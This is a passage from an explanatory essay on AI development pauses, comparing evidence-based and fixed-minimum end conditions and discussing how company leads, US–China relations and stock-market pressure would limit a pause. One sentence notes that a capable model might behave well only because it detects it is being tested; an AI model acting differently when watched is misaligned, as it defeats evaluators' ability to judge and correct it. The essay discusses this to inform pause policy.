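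If meeting safety thresholds ended a pause, developers would have a reason to do safety work quickly, but also a reason to make the thresholds easy. Anthropic relaxed one of its security conditions in the same month that it had to meet it. An outside judge would help if it had good tests. Good tests often exist for containment. Engineers can check whether they have closed a network route, and once they have, waiting another month achieves little. Alignment is harder to test because a capable model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Weak evidence could therefore end the pause too soon, and a fixed minimum would at least guarantee some time.

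The two approaches can be combined by setting a minimum period and then requiring evidence. Anthropic's delay of "at least six weeks" is a little like this, except that Anthropic judges the evidence itself. The details matter most if the evidence is still unclear when the minimum period ends. Amodei's waiting rule would then let the company go ahead unless an agency has lengthened the wait or the government blocks the model, while *Coordinated Pausing* would keep it stopped. The second rule is safer, and it makes the company, which knows most about the model, produce the evidence.

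A pause can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. Under Plan C, a company has to end its pause when its rival gets too close, even if its preparations are unfinished. Under the early American pause that Lifland's group wants, companies would resume if talks with China failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. Someone would have to decide when the talks had failed, and companies losing money would have an incentive to conclude this early.

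### Who could keep a pause going

A company that pauses alone can pause until its lead runs out. In November 2026, that lead might have been about a week. If its American rivals also stopped, voluntarily or because the government made them, the pause could last as long as the lead over China, perhaps 4 to 11 months on the estimates above. A longer pause would require China to take part, and other countries would eventually matter too.

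In September 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed interested in slowing down. Trump wanted to protect the American lead, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. The two governments now have a hotline for AI incidents, which might help them trust each other but gives neither any power over the other's training runs.

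The risk to the stock market would also make a pause hard to extend. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI. If a government announced another six months, share prices could fall and reduce the savings of millions of voters, who would feel that loss long before they saw any benefit.

Amodei's agency would face this pressure each time it wanted to extend a wait, because it would have to act before the 60 or 90 days ran out. Under MIRI's treaty, the halt would continue by default, and the governments that wanted to restart would have to persuade the others.
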